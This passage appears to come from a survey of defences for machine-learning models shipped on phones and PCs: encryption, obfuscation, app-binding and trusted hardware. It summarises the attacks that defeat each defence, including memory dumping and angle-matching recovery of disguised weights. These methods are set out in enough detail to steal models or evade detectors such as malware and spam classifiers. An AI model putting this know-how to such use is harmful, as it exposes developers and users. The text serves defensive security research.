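where $p_b$ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value $b$. (This $H$ is unrelated to the hash function above.) If all 256 values are equally common, the entropy is 8 bits per byte, the maximum. Good encryption makes a file look random, so its entropy comes very close to 8. Readable models mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers counted a model as encrypted above 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which also score high.

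Of the 1,468 apps, 602 (41%) had no encryption on their models. An app can contain several models, and 4,254 of the 6,522 models were unprotected. That is 65%, although the paper prints 77%.

On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. Much of the difference probably comes from the kits that developers bought, because developers seem to use encryption when the vendor has already built it in. More than 79% of apps using the kit from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition models, had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of apps built on TensorFlow, Google's free library.

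The survey missed some machine-learning apps. When the researchers tested their tool on 219 known ones, it overlooked 30, all of which used uncommon libraries. They also found 109 apps that contained a model library but no model, and concluded that these must download their models later.

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Apple ships in its own operating systems, which do things like filter text messages and predict when a phone will finish charging. They collected 1,137 model files and bundles from iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, mostly from software released in 2025 and 2026. They found readable weights in 368 of them, and their analysis tool recognised no encryption in any of the file formats. Apple has offered model encryption to outside developers since 2020 but doesn't appear to use it for these models.

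The figure of 368 doesn't mean that Apple protected the other 769. The automatic scan couldn't interpret many of the weight files, and the researchers read those with tools written for each format. The total also counts each model once for every platform that ships it. Of the 281 weight files that the scan classed as readable, 43 passed only because the sampled part contained a single repeated value, which is weak evidence that a file is readable. The count therefore can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages for Android apps. It does show that a large company can still ship models without encryption, including one that filters messages from strangers.

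### Finding decrypted models in memory

Sun and colleagues also tested how well encryption protected models when an attacker ran the app on their own phone. They used simple methods to see what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do.

The researchers chose 82 apps with apparently encrypted models and added monitoring code to each app as it ran. By default, the code copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them. By then the app has fully loaded and decrypted its model. Programs also release memory through only a few functions, so the releases are easy to monitor. If this failed, the researchers tried copying the model as the app loaded or decrypted it, or copied the app's whole working memory.

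They then had to work out which blocks contained models. Common formats include recognisable words, such as the names of layer types. For unknown formats, they looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file, because programmers usually reserve that much space for the decrypted version. They checked candidates with public software that reads model files.

The researchers got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 of the 82 apps and recovered decrypted models from 18 of those 29, or 62%, though the paper gives 66%. Most of the other 53 apps couldn't be tested. Some wouldn't install or allow monitoring, and many Chinese loan and banking apps required a local phone number or bank account. A few didn't use encryption or machine learning. A local criminal could get past the registration requirements more easily than researchers in Boston could. But the researchers chose the Chinese apps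 partly because their models were popular, so the 62% isn't a reliable estimate for encrypted apps in general.

The 18 successes affected many more than 18 apps, because developers who buy the same kit ship the same encrypted model. Only 22% of the encrypted models in the survey appeared in just one app, and one model that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera appeared in 81. In all, 347 of the 866 apps that encrypted their models, about 40%, used the recovered models with the same protection. An attacker who wants to evade a well-defended banking app can therefore look for the same model in a photo app that needs no registration.

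Extra layers of encryption didn't help in the cases the researchers describe. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive. Another app encrypted both the model and the code that ran it. The researchers recovered readable models from both apps, because each app had removed every layer of encryption before running the model.

The developer of one malware detector left the model file readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features the model used, such as the permissions an app requests. The developer assumed that nobody could use the model without knowing its inputs. The researchers recovered the list when the app decrypted it. A malware author could use the same list to learn exactly which properties of a file affected the result.

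Sun and colleagues measured how easily attackers can get a model, but they didn't use these models to build adversarial examples. Studies like Zhou and colleagues' cover that evasion step. Sun and colleagues' extraction tool has also proved less general than the headline figure suggests. *THEMIS* (2025), which presents a watermarking system, tried the same approach on several apps, and it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. *THEMIS* then traced which functions each app called while its model ran, because developers often write their own decryption functions, which no fixed list can fully cover. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that *DEMISTIFY*, another tool for extracting and reusing models from apps, got 82.73% of models to run.

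### Why decryption for use exposes the model

For 12 of the 15 extracted models that the paper lists, the researchers copied the model just as the app released the memory holding it. Overwriting the model with zeros before releasing the memory would have blocked this method, but an attacker can then copy the model a little earlier, as the researchers did with the other three.

The underlying problem is that an ordinary processor can only calculate with readable numbers. One layer of a neural network typically computes

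$$y=\sigma(Ax+b),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $A$ and $b$ contain the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function. If the processor multiplied $x$ by an encrypted version of $A$, the result would be meaningless. The true values of $A$ therefore have to be available at the moment of multiplication. An app can decrypt one layer at a time and erase it before moving to the next, so that the whole model is never in memory at once. An attacker who can pause the app simply copies each layer in turn. Cryptographers have developed ways to compute on encrypted numbers, but these are far slower than ordinary arithmetic, and neither Core ML nor Knox uses them.

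Encryption normally protects a message from everyone except its intended recipient, but in offline evasion the attacker is the intended recipient. They own the phone and installed the app legitimately, and the app has to decrypt the model for them. Film and music companies have the same problem with copy protection, which is presumably why Apple could reuse FairPlay for models. Keeping the weights unreadable during use requires hardware that decrypts and runs the model in isolation from the rest of the device.

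Even if encryption hid the weights perfectly, an attacker could still run the model and see its answers. Agyemang and colleagues tested the filter that sorts text messages for English-speaking users in India. Inserting invisible characters changed its answer on 13 of 20 messages that it had classified correctly. The researchers needed only to run the model on the altered messages and compare the answers, which someone with the kind of access Pastuszak had could also do with an encrypted model. The test was small and measured the model's labels, not whether the messages reached an inbox.

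Such trials are also quick. Apple's text-message classifiers took 13 to 52 milliseconds per message on the researchers' virtual iPhone. At that speed, 1,000 queries would take less than a minute, and NIST gives that number as a typical upper limit for recent black-box attacks.

### What encryption still achieves

Encryption stops people from copying models in bulk. Zhou and colleagues could search so many apps for readable models because a program can unpack an app's files without running the app. With encrypted models, an attacker has to install each app, get past its registration and make it use the model. Sun and colleagues set aside two hours per app for this. Huang and colleagues point out that custom encryption and unusual model libraries make extraction considerably harder, since standard tools don't recognise them. The extra work matters most for models of modest value, because an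 attacker who expects to make money by evading a particular malware detector will spend the two hours, and probably much more.

Language models are shortening the delay that encryption imposes on attackers. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports that they cut the time needed to analyse five commercial endpoint security products, which protect individual computers, from weeks to days. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026) reports that Chester's team used them to recover encrypted detection rules and local models from such products. Elze and Chester both work for companies that test their clients' defences, and they describe their own results without a controlled comparison. Still, vendors should probably no longer expect a complicated encryption scheme to occupy attackers until the next update.

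Encryption also protects the model file where it is stored but not run. Samsung says developers can put an encrypted Knox package on a public server without exposing the model. Someone who breaks into a download server can't read the model if the keys are kept elsewhere. The same is true of someone who obtains a backup, or who finds a lost phone and can read its storage but can't unlock it or get its keys.

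A key server gives the developer some control after release. It can refuse keys to an app version with a known weakness or to a customer whose account looks suspicious. It also receives a request whenever a new device tries to load the model, so an attacker who sets up a test machine leaves at least one trace. However, the model can't load for the first time without a connection. Katti and Durant advise developers to handle that failure in the app, for instance by asking the user to try again later.

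After a device first loads the model, the developer's control depends on where the key is stored. A Core ML device keeps its key and doesn't need to fetch it again, so refusing to supply the key affects only devices that haven't yet loaded the model. A developer could cut off existing users by making the app request a new key at every launch, but the app would then stop working offline, and offline use is a common reason for putting the model on the phone. No scheme can recover weights that an attacker has already copied.

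## Obfuscating the model and tying it to one app

Obfuscation leaves the weights readable in memory while the app runs, but is meant to make what an attacker reads there less useful. The developer hides what each layer does or stores weights that differ from those the model learned in training.

Mingyi Zhou and co-authors built three obfuscation tools for TensorFlow Lite. Several of these researchers also built REOM, the tool that restored gradients in shipped models.

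### Disguising the model file

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, presented a tool that changes both the model file and the library that runs it. Take a toy malware detector with three layers. Its input is a row $x$ of four numbers that describe a file, and it computes

$$h_1=\sigma(xW_1),\qquad h_2=\sigma(h_1W_2),\qquad y=h_2W_3.$$

$W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are the weights, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers output four, three and two numbers, and the last layer's two numbers are the scores for "malicious" and "harmless". An ordinary model file records each layer's type, weights, output size and connections. ModelObfuscator falsifies or removes these records in five steps.

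| Step | What the toy model's file now shows | Why the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Three random names instead of "FullyConnected" three times | The library has a copy of the layer's code under each random name |
| Hiding parameters in code | No weights | Each copy of the code contains its layer's weights |
| Disguising structure | Four outputs for every layer, or random numbers of outputs | The library ignores the listed sizes |
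| Adding shortcuts | An extra link from layer 1 to layer 3 | The library ignores the link |
| Adding layers | A fourth layer between layers 1 and 3 | Layer 3 ignores the new layer's output |

On ten real models, these steps slowed inference by about 1% and increased memory use by about 20%. The apps also grew by 3.2 to 59.8 MB, because the library needs separate code for every renamed layer.

The tests of its protection used attacks that analyse the model file. Before obfuscation, three conversion tools each handled nine or ten of the ten models, and a parser read all ten. Smart App Attack, which looks for a similar public model to use as a surrogate, identified eight. After all five obfuscation steps, none of these attacks worked on any model. Renaming alone stopped the converters and the parser, but Smart App Attack still identified all eight models. Moving the weights into code reduced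 that to two, and only the combination of steps reduced it to zero. Stopping Smart App Attack matters most for evasion, because an evader may need only a good surrogate.

Zhou and colleagues also tried three standard gradient attacks on the obfuscated models, and all three failed because the attack software couldn't read the new format. This shows that existing tools need changes, but it is weak evidence that obfuscation would stop an attacker willing to make them. The researchers acknowledge that someone could recover the model from the compiled library with a lot of manual work, and that obfuscation doesn't stop attacks based on queries.

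### Recovering the weights while the model runs

A year later, *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that the manual work was unnecessary. The file still has to specify which code the library runs for each layer, so the paper's attack tool, DLModelExplorer, follows each random name to its code and records the weights when the code loads them. It finds the false layers by making each layer in turn pass its input on unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, the layer was false. The tool then works out what the real layers do from the sizes and values of their inputs and outputs.

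On the same ten models, DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weights to within 0.0001 of the originals and correctly sorted 99.89% of the layers into real and false. The process took 5 to 20 minutes per model. ModelObfuscator therefore stops an attacker who only unpacks the app but barely delays one who can monitor it as it runs.

### Storing weights that are right only together

The same paper's defence, DynaMO, keeps the original weights out of memory even while the model runs. The idea is easiest to see with two layers that have no $\sigma$ between them, so that the model computes $xW_1W_2$. The developer picks a matrix $A$ that has an inverse, and stores $W_1A$ and $A^{-1}W_2$ in place of $W_1$ and $W_2$. The output is unchanged:

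$$x(W_1A)(A^{-1}W_2)=xW_1W_2.$$

An attacker who records the first layer gets $W_1A$ instead of $W_1$, and that layer outputs $xW_1A$ instead of $xW_1$. Each stored matrix differs from the original, but the changes cancel out when the model runs.

DynaMO disguises the weights with a single number $a$ between 0 and 1, which is simpler than using a full matrix. It multiplies one layer by $a$ and a later layer by $1/a$. If $a=0.25$, a weight of 0.8 in the earlier layer becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.5 in the later one becomes 2, so their product is still 0.4.

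A single number also passes through $\sigma$, because $\sigma(az)=a\,\sigma(z)$ when $a$ is positive, whereas most matrices would mix positive and negative values and change the result. Many phone models use a version of $\sigma$ that also cuts off values above a limit $\beta$, often 6. For these, DynaMO adds a layer that divides by $a$ and applies the cut-off again:

$$\sigma_\beta\!\left(\tfrac{1}{a}\,\sigma_\beta(az)\right)=\sigma_\beta(z),\qquad 0<a<1.$$

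With $a=0.5$ and $\beta=6$, a value of 10 becomes 5, then 10 again, then 6, which is what the original model would produce. If $a$ were 2, a value of 4 would become 8, then 6 after the first cut-off, then 3, which is wrong.

DynaMO randomly chooses which layers to couple, and they need not be adjacent. It also uses the added layers for some of the rescaling, so an attacker who removes one changes the model's output.

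Against DynaMO, DLModelExplorer's weight extraction rate fell from 98.76% to 52.52%, and the attack recognised only 0.5% of the added layers. The protected models used 74.8 MB of memory on average, 28.1% more than the 58.4 MB used by unprotected ones. Most of the increase comes from ModelObfuscator's older steps, which DynaMO applies first. Models protected only by ModelObfuscator used 72.8 MB. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme* and got similar extraction rates, 97.76% for ModelObfuscator and 51.60% for DynaMO.

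However, DLModelExplorer was written to defeat the older obfuscation, and an attacker who knew about the coupling would probably do better. Multiplying a layer by one number leaves the ratios between its weights unchanged, so an attacker with a similar public model could compare the two and estimate $a$. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, used a similar weakness to build accurate copies of protected models in a related setting, where a device disguises weights before sending them to an untrusted graphics processor.

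Zhou and colleagues argue that developers needn't disguise every weight, since attackers can't tell which ones are disguised. *MirageNet* (2026), also about models split between protected hardware and a graphics processor, argues that attackers can tell, because sorted weights normally form a smooth curve and partial obfuscation leaves visible anomalies in it. DynaMO's obfuscation may be harder to detect this way because it rescales a layer evenly.

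The extraction rate is also a poor measure for evasion because it counts a rescaled weight as a failure, even though an evader doesn't need the original weights. Someone who copies every stored layer, including the added ones, gets a network with the same outputs and input gradients as the original. DLModelExplorer misclassified nearly all the added layers as real, but this doesn't hinder evasion because a working copy needs those layers.

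The attacker also has to know what each layer does, and the share of layers that DLModelExplorer named correctly fell from 98.39% to 57.60%. Much of this drop seems to come from the added layers. For three of the ten models, the published figures imply that the attack still named every real layer correctly. The DynaMO experiments didn't test adversarial examples built from what the attack recovered, so they don't show how much the coupling would hinder an evader.

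### Replacing the model file with program code

In *Model-less Is the Best Model*, Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2024) replaced the model file with a C++ program. Their tool, CustomDLCoder, reads a model and collects from TensorFlow Lite's source code only the parts each layer needs on a particular device. It then fills in the settings and assembles the program. If some settings are unknown, it tries the possible combinations until the program's outputs match the original model's on 100 random inputs. The developer then compiles the program and can apply ordinary code obfuscation to it.

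Unusually for a protection, this made models faster and reduced their memory use. On a phone, 11 models ran 24.3% faster on average and used 36.0% less memory. On a PC, they ran 21.8% faster and used 68.8% less memory, but the researchers ran the original models on the PC through Python, which may account for part of the difference.

The researchers tested CustomDLCoder against a file parser, Smart App Attack and a tool that searches app packages for keywords that reveal a model. The keyword search found all 11 models when ModelObfuscator protected them, because they still had model files, but it found none of the CustomDLCoder programs. The file converters had no model files to convert. The experiments didn't cover an attacker who takes the compiled program apart or monitors it as it runs. That would be a more important test of this design, because the program must still contain and use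 the weights.

*NeuroDeX* rebuilds models from the programs that deep-learning compilers produce, and it worked across different compiler settings and on models with 8-bit and similar weights. Its results may not carry over directly to CustomDLCoder, which generates code differently. But CustomDLCoder takes its code from a public library, so an attacker can compile the same functions and look for matches.

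### Tying the model to one app

MMGuard, a tool for Android apps that Hua, Li and Wang, in *MMGuard*, describe, makes a copied model file useless in any other app. The developer supplies a secret token, by default the app's signature. A random-number generator seeded with a hash $s$ of the token produces a key $K$ as large as the weights $W$ of a chosen layer. The model file stores $W-K$, and a modified library in the app generates $K$ again and adds it back:

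$$K=G(s),\qquad (W-K)+K=W.$$

An app with the wrong token adds the wrong numbers. In the researchers' example, the genuine app recognised a dining table and a rocking chair in a photo, while the copied model classified the same photo as a purse. At start-up, the library also compares a hash of the model file with a stored value and stops if someone has altered the file.

These checks added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up time across five models, an increase of 50% to 69%. The largest model took almost a second longer. Once loaded, the models ran at most 3% slower. MMGuard protected 37 of 58 real apps automatically and failed on the others mainly because of unsupported formats and layer types.

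MMGuard prevents an attacker from converting the model file into a form with gradients and using it straight away, since the weights in the file are wrong. But the genuine app has the right token, so an attacker can install it, give it altered photos and read the answers, as Pastuszak did with an encrypted Core ML model. An attacker who also wants the weights can record them after the library has added $K$ back. Keeping the hash in protected hardware or on a server, as Hua and colleagues suggest, doesn't prevent this. Huang and colleagues point out that schemes of this kind depend on code on the user's device, which an attacker can study, modify or monitor.

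Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to the obfuscator in MindSpore, another model library. The obfuscator restores the correct computation only when the app passes it certain extra values, and an attacker can find these by unpacking the app.

Song and colleagues tie the model to a user instead of an app. Their scheme, KeyObf, disguises layers as DynaMO does but splits the correction $1/a$ into two factors. One factor is in the model and the other comes from the user's key, so an attacker who only bypasses the credential check still gets wrong answers. The key restricts who can use the model but doesn't hide the weights any further, since DLModelExplorer extracted 48.9% of them with or without it. The scheme assumes that outsiders can't obtain a valid key, but a malware author who buys the product gets one with it.

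### Why the same function remains exposed

Each of these tools has to preserve the model's behaviour. If $f$ is the original model and $f'$ is the protected one running with the right key, then, apart from tiny rounding errors,

$$f'(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

An attack that uses only the model's answers therefore works just as well on the obfuscated model $f'$. If an attacker needs 1,000 queries to find an adversarial example for the original, they need about 1,000 for $f'$. Obfuscation doesn't slow the queries down much either, because developers want protected models to run as fast as the originals. Even an obfuscator that revealed nothing about the inside of the model would leave an attacker with unlimited private black-box access.

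Real obfuscators also reveal some information about the model they hide. Huang and colleagues note that disguised weights, coupled layers and generated code must all combine into the original function when an authorised user runs the model. An attacker who controls the device can record the intermediate states of this process and work backwards from them. DynaMO makes each state less informative on its own, but the attacker can record all of them.

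Obfuscation can still help against an attacker who would otherwise use gradients. In the REOM experiments, attacks with restored gradients succeeded far more often than attacks prepared on surrogates, so an obfuscator that forced attackers to use surrogates would be valuable. But those surrogate attacks didn't use the target model's outputs, which anyone with the app can collect. The obfuscation papers don't report how often attacks succeed when the attacker can query the protected app without limit.

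Obfuscation also delays attackers, though probably for less time than its designers expected. ModelObfuscator's designers relied on attackers having to analyse a compiled library by hand, but their own later tool reduced that work to minutes. Attackers will need new tools for new schemes, but language models now speed up this kind of analysis, as Elze and Chester reported for security products. A developer can obfuscate the model differently in each release, but this helps only if the attacker's tool depends on details that change.

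## Running the model in isolated hardware

Encryption and obfuscation leave a working model in memory that the device's owner can read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the model in memory that even the operating system can't read. If the hardware works as designed, the owner can run the model and see its outputs but can't copy the weights.

### How the provider decides where to send the weights

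Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues, in *MLCapsule*, designed a way for a company to run its model on customers' computers without giving them the weights. Their prototype uses SGX, a feature of some Intel processors that lets a program create a protected area called an enclave. The model reaches the enclave in these steps:

1. The customer downloads the enclave's code, which contains no weights, and starts it.
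2. The processor produces a report that nobody can forge, identifying the code in the enclave. This is attestation.
3. The provider checks the report and the customer's account, then sends the weights in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.
4. The enclave encrypts the weights again with a key that the processor derives for that enclave alone, and the app stores the result on disk. This is called sealing.
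5. For each query, the app passes the input and the sealed weights to the enclave. The enclave decrypts one layer at a time, runs it, and finally returns the answer.

A paying customer with a genuine device passes the check in step 3, just as they would pass a key server's check for an encrypted model file. But here the weights go only to code that the provider wrote. If the customer changes that code to print the weights, the report changes and the provider sends nothing. Samsung's Knox protects its keys in a similar way but decrypts the model outside the isolated area, whereas MLCapsule keeps the decrypted weights inside.

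MLCapsule hides only the weights. Hanzlik and colleagues assume that everyone knows the network's structure.

### The cost of running the whole model inside

Hanzlik and colleagues timed the same layers inside and outside an enclave on one desktop processor. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, took about 1.2 times as long inside on average and 2.3 times as long at worst. Dense layers, which connect every input to every output, took up to 25 times as long. That factor fell to about 3 when they switched off compiler optimisation, so they suspect that the compiler speeds up ordinary code more than enclave code.

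The enclave also had only 90 MB of usable memory, but a dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 64 MB for its weights and another 64 MB for the encrypted copy. Running that layer took one second. Decrypting the weights 2 MB at a time cut this to about a tenth of a second.

Modern language models have far larger layers. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, calculate that a single weight matrix in one of the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B, a fairly small language model, takes up 112 MB. They list these typical limits:

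| TEE | Protected memory |
|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone, found in phones | 16–64 MB |
| Intel SGX, first version | About 128 MB |
| Intel SGX, second version | About 128 MB on PCs, gigabytes on servers |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Gigabytes |

The TEEs with plenty of memory are mostly in servers, while an evader usually buys a phone or a PC.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor can't use the graphics processor, which does most of the arithmetic in ordinary machine learning. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model in a TEE can make it 50 times slower. For language models, *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) gives a figure of 112 times.

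Some newer designs still keep the whole model inside the TEE. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses TrustZone to protect language models on phones. One problem it addresses is that keeping the weights in protected memory all the time makes the phone answer faster but prevents other apps from using that memory. *ASGARD* extends the TEE on existing Arm chips to cover the built-in AI accelerator, with almost no reported slowdown. Nvidia sells server graphics processors with their own protected mode, though Saini and colleagues note that limited availability has held back the use of such hardware.

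Most researchers have instead tried to protect part of the model and run the rest on the ordinary graphics processor.

### Keeping only some layers inside

The simplest partial design puts a few important layers in the TEE and leaves the others readable. Designers assumed that an attacker could learn little from the readable layers alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption against an attacker who also had a public base model.

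Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on their own data. The attacker works out which public model the company started from and downloads it. They replace its layers with the fine-tuned layers they can read on the device and keep the public versions of the rest. They then train this combined model briefly on answers from the protected model. Fine-tuning changes every layer a little, so the readable layers already contain much of what the model learned from the private data.

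The researchers tried this on 12 combinations of image classifier and dataset. For each design, the table shows the average accuracy of the stolen copy divided by the accuracy an attacker achieved when the whole model was in the TEE.

| Design | What the TEE holds | Relative accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model inside | Everything | 1.00 |
| TEESlice | Small parts trained on private data | 1.23 |
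| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | 3.76 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | 3.91 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 |
| ShadowNet | The simple steps between layers, with disguised weights outside | 4.28 |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |

For one ten-category image classifier, the copy stolen from DarkneTZ was 87.8% accurate, compared with 93.0% for the unprotected model. With the whole model inside the TEE, the attacker's copy was 14.6% accurate, little better than guessing. Ratios relative to this low baseline look dramatic. The number of answers the attacker could collect was less than 1% of the number of training examples, whereas an evader with their own device can collect many more.

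These accuracy figures measure model theft. Zhang and colleagues also recorded an "attack success rate", which in this literature usually means how often adversarial examples built on the copy fool the original. They report that it agreed with the accuracy results, so the partial designs probably do little against evasion either.

Moving more layers into the TEE helps, but a developer can't easily tell how many are enough. Zhang and colleagues tested protecting one classifier by hiding its last layers. They had to put the whole model in the TEE for two datasets, but only 39% of the computation for the other two. They found no way to predict how much to protect without running the attack.

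Their own design, TEESlice, separates the model before training it. The owner takes a public model, leaves its weights unchanged and adds small private parts, called slices. The owner trains only the slices on the private data, and only the slices need to stay secret. The graphics processor runs the public model while the TEE runs the slices. TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the protected computation that the other designs needed for the same security, and it didn't reduce accuracy. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to large models fine-tuned with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Putting every adapter in the TEE causes long delays as data moves in and out, so AegisGuard protects only the adapters that would help a thief most.

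TEESlice reveals exactly which public model an evader should use as a surrogate. This may not help much on its own, since surrogates did poorly in the REOM experiments, but the evader can use the device's outputs to improve the surrogate.

### Sending disguised weights to the graphics processor

The other partial design lets the graphics processor do nearly all the arithmetic but gives it disguised weights. The TEE then corrects the results. Suppose a layer has to compute $XW$, where $X$ holds the inputs and $W$ the private weights. The TEE could add a matrix of random numbers $R$ to the weights and subtract its effect afterwards:

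$$X(W+R)-XR=XW.$$

This would hide $W$ very well. But Zhou and colleagues point out in their 2026 study of disguised language models that computing $XR$ takes as much work as computing $XW$, so the TEE might as well compute $XW$ itself.

Designers therefore choose disguises that are cheap to undo. The TEE can shuffle the columns of $W$ and multiply each column by a secret number. If $D$ is a matrix that does the multiplying and $\Pi$ is one that does the shuffling, the graphics processor receives $\widetilde W=WD\Pi$ and the TEE recovers the right answer with

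$$XW=(X\widetilde W)\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1}.$$

The correction only puts columns back in order and divides them by known numbers. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a common size, this takes hundreds of times less arithmetic than the full multiplication.

These schemes keep the correction for their disguised weights in the TEE, whereas DynaMO puts the correction for its rescaled weights in the app. An evader who copies the weights from the graphics processor gets a network that gives useless answers until they remove the disguise.

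The disguise has a weakness, because shuffling and rescaling columns don't change their directions. Suppose the private weights have the columns $(3,4)$ and $(1,0)$. The TEE doubles the first, multiplies the second by five and swaps them, so the attacker sees $(5,0)$ and $(6,8)$. The attacker also has the public base model, whose columns are $(3.1,3.9)$ and $(1,0.1)$. Fine-tuning moved them only slightly. The attacker measures the angle between each disguised column and each public one:

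| Disguised column | Angle to $(3.1,3.9)$ | Angle to $(1,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(5,0)$ | 51.5° | 5.7° |
| $(6,8)$ | 1.6° | 47.4° |

The smallest angles show that $(6,8)$ was originally the first column and $(5,0)$ the second. The attacker then shrinks each disguised column to the length of the matching public column, which gives about $(2.99,3.99)$ and $(1.00,0)$. These are almost exactly the private weights, much closer than the public weights were.

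*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this to real models with an attack called ArrowMatch. Real columns have hundreds of numbers, so unrelated columns are nearly always at right angles, which makes the matching easier. The researchers measured cosine distance, which is 0 for columns that point the same way and 1 for columns at right angles. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from its own public version and 0.80 from the next closest one.

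ArrowMatch worked against five schemes, including ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard, on image and language models. In the models with reported recovery rates, it returned over 99% of the columns to their original positions and recovered their lengths to within 2%. After brief training on a few answers from the protected model, the copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those made without access to any weights, compared with 1.70 times for copies of unprotected models. Zhang and colleagues had earlier recovered 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights using a public model.

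GroupCover mixes columns together, which changes their directions. Wang and colleagues left it out of their attack because the TEE needs much more arithmetic to undo the mixing.

### How ArrowCloak hid the directions and how researchers broke it

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence called ArrowCloak. The TEE chooses a secret column $v$ and adds a different multiple of it to every private column. If $w_i$ is a private column, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers, the disguised column is

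$$\widetilde w_i=p_iw_i+q_iv.$$

The TEE then shuffles the columns as before. To correct a result, it computes $Xv$ once, subtracts $q_i Xv$ from each column of the result, and divides by $p_i$. This still takes little computation because $v$ is a single column.

In the small example, let $v=(1,4)$. The TEE adds $2v$ to $(5,0)$, which gives $(7,8)$, and subtracts $2v$ from $(6,8)$, which gives $(4,0)$. An attacker who matches by angle now pairs each column with the wrong public column.

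Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch attack produced copies only 1.10 times as accurate as those made without any weights. On a machine with SGX, ArrowCloak ran an image model in 324 milliseconds, compared with 778 when the TEE ran the whole model. A language model with 1.5 billion weights took 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds entirely in the TEE.

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as solving "learning with errors", a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this argument fails. Wang and colleagues needed to prove that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but they only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble that problem. Rounding the terms to whole numbers also made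 the rewritten equation incorrect, and its numbers didn't have the randomness that learning with errors requires.

A failed proof doesn't mean that a scheme is breakable, but Liu and colleagues also broke it. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, exploits the fact that ArrowCloak adds the same $v$ to every column. When hundreds of columns all contain a large amount of one direction, that direction stands out, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds it. The attacker then removes that direction from every column, disguised and public. If $P$ is the operation that removes it, then $Pv=0$ and

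$$P\widetilde w_i=p_i\,Pw_i.$$

With the direction $v$ removed, each disguised column points the same way as its private counterpart, so the attacker can match them by angle again. The columns in the example are too short for this, since removing one direction from a column of two numbers leaves only one. A column in BERT-base, a widely used language model, has at least 768 numbers, so removing one direction hardly matters. The attacker then estimates $p_i$ and the amount of $v$ in each column, and reverses the disguise.

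The attack needs the public base model and the disguised weights but no queries. Across six models, it correctly matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns. The rebuilt copies of the three classifiers among them gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack took about 11.5 seconds on BERT-base. The researchers didn't build adversarial examples on the copies, but the copies should be excellent surrogates because they agree with the originals so often and the attacker can compute their gradients.

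An obvious fix is to use many secret columns instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on a version of BERT-base that classifies text as positive or negative, so a random guess would agree with the original model about half the time. They also compared the amount of arithmetic the TEE needs to correct the results with the amount it would need to run all the protected multiplications itself.

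| Secret columns | Copy agrees with the original | TEE's correction work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The disguise becomes effective only when it saves the TEE no arithmetic.

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues (a different team from the one that built DynaMO) published a more general attack called Collapse. They showed that the weight disguises in many published schemes combine four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, changing a few individual weights, and adding a mask built from a few secret columns. None of these hides the directions completely. Many schemes change their secret numbers regularly so that an attacker can't study one disguise for long. Collapse exploits these changes, because each one gives the attacker another view of the same weights, and comparing at least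 four views lets the attacker subtract the mask.

Collapse's copies of models protected by ArrowCloak averaged 90.3% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for unprotected models and 62.5% for copies made without the weights. Collapse did equally well against LoRO, where its copies were 1.45 times as accurate as those made without the weights. Xiong had reported a ratio of only 0.94 for copies stolen from LoRO.

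Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise that mixes both rows and columns. It lowered the copies' average accuracy to 62.2% and took about as long to run as ArrowCloak. But ArrowCloak also looked strong until someone designed an attack for it, and Zhou and colleagues tested the new disguise only against the original form of Collapse. They say they don't claim it is secure against other attacks.

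All these matching attacks need the public model that the private one came from. Wang and colleagues suggest that disguises that take little computation may still protect a model that its owner trained from scratch. One example would be a malware detector that a security company trains from scratch on its own files.

### Reusing noise that the TEE prepared in advance

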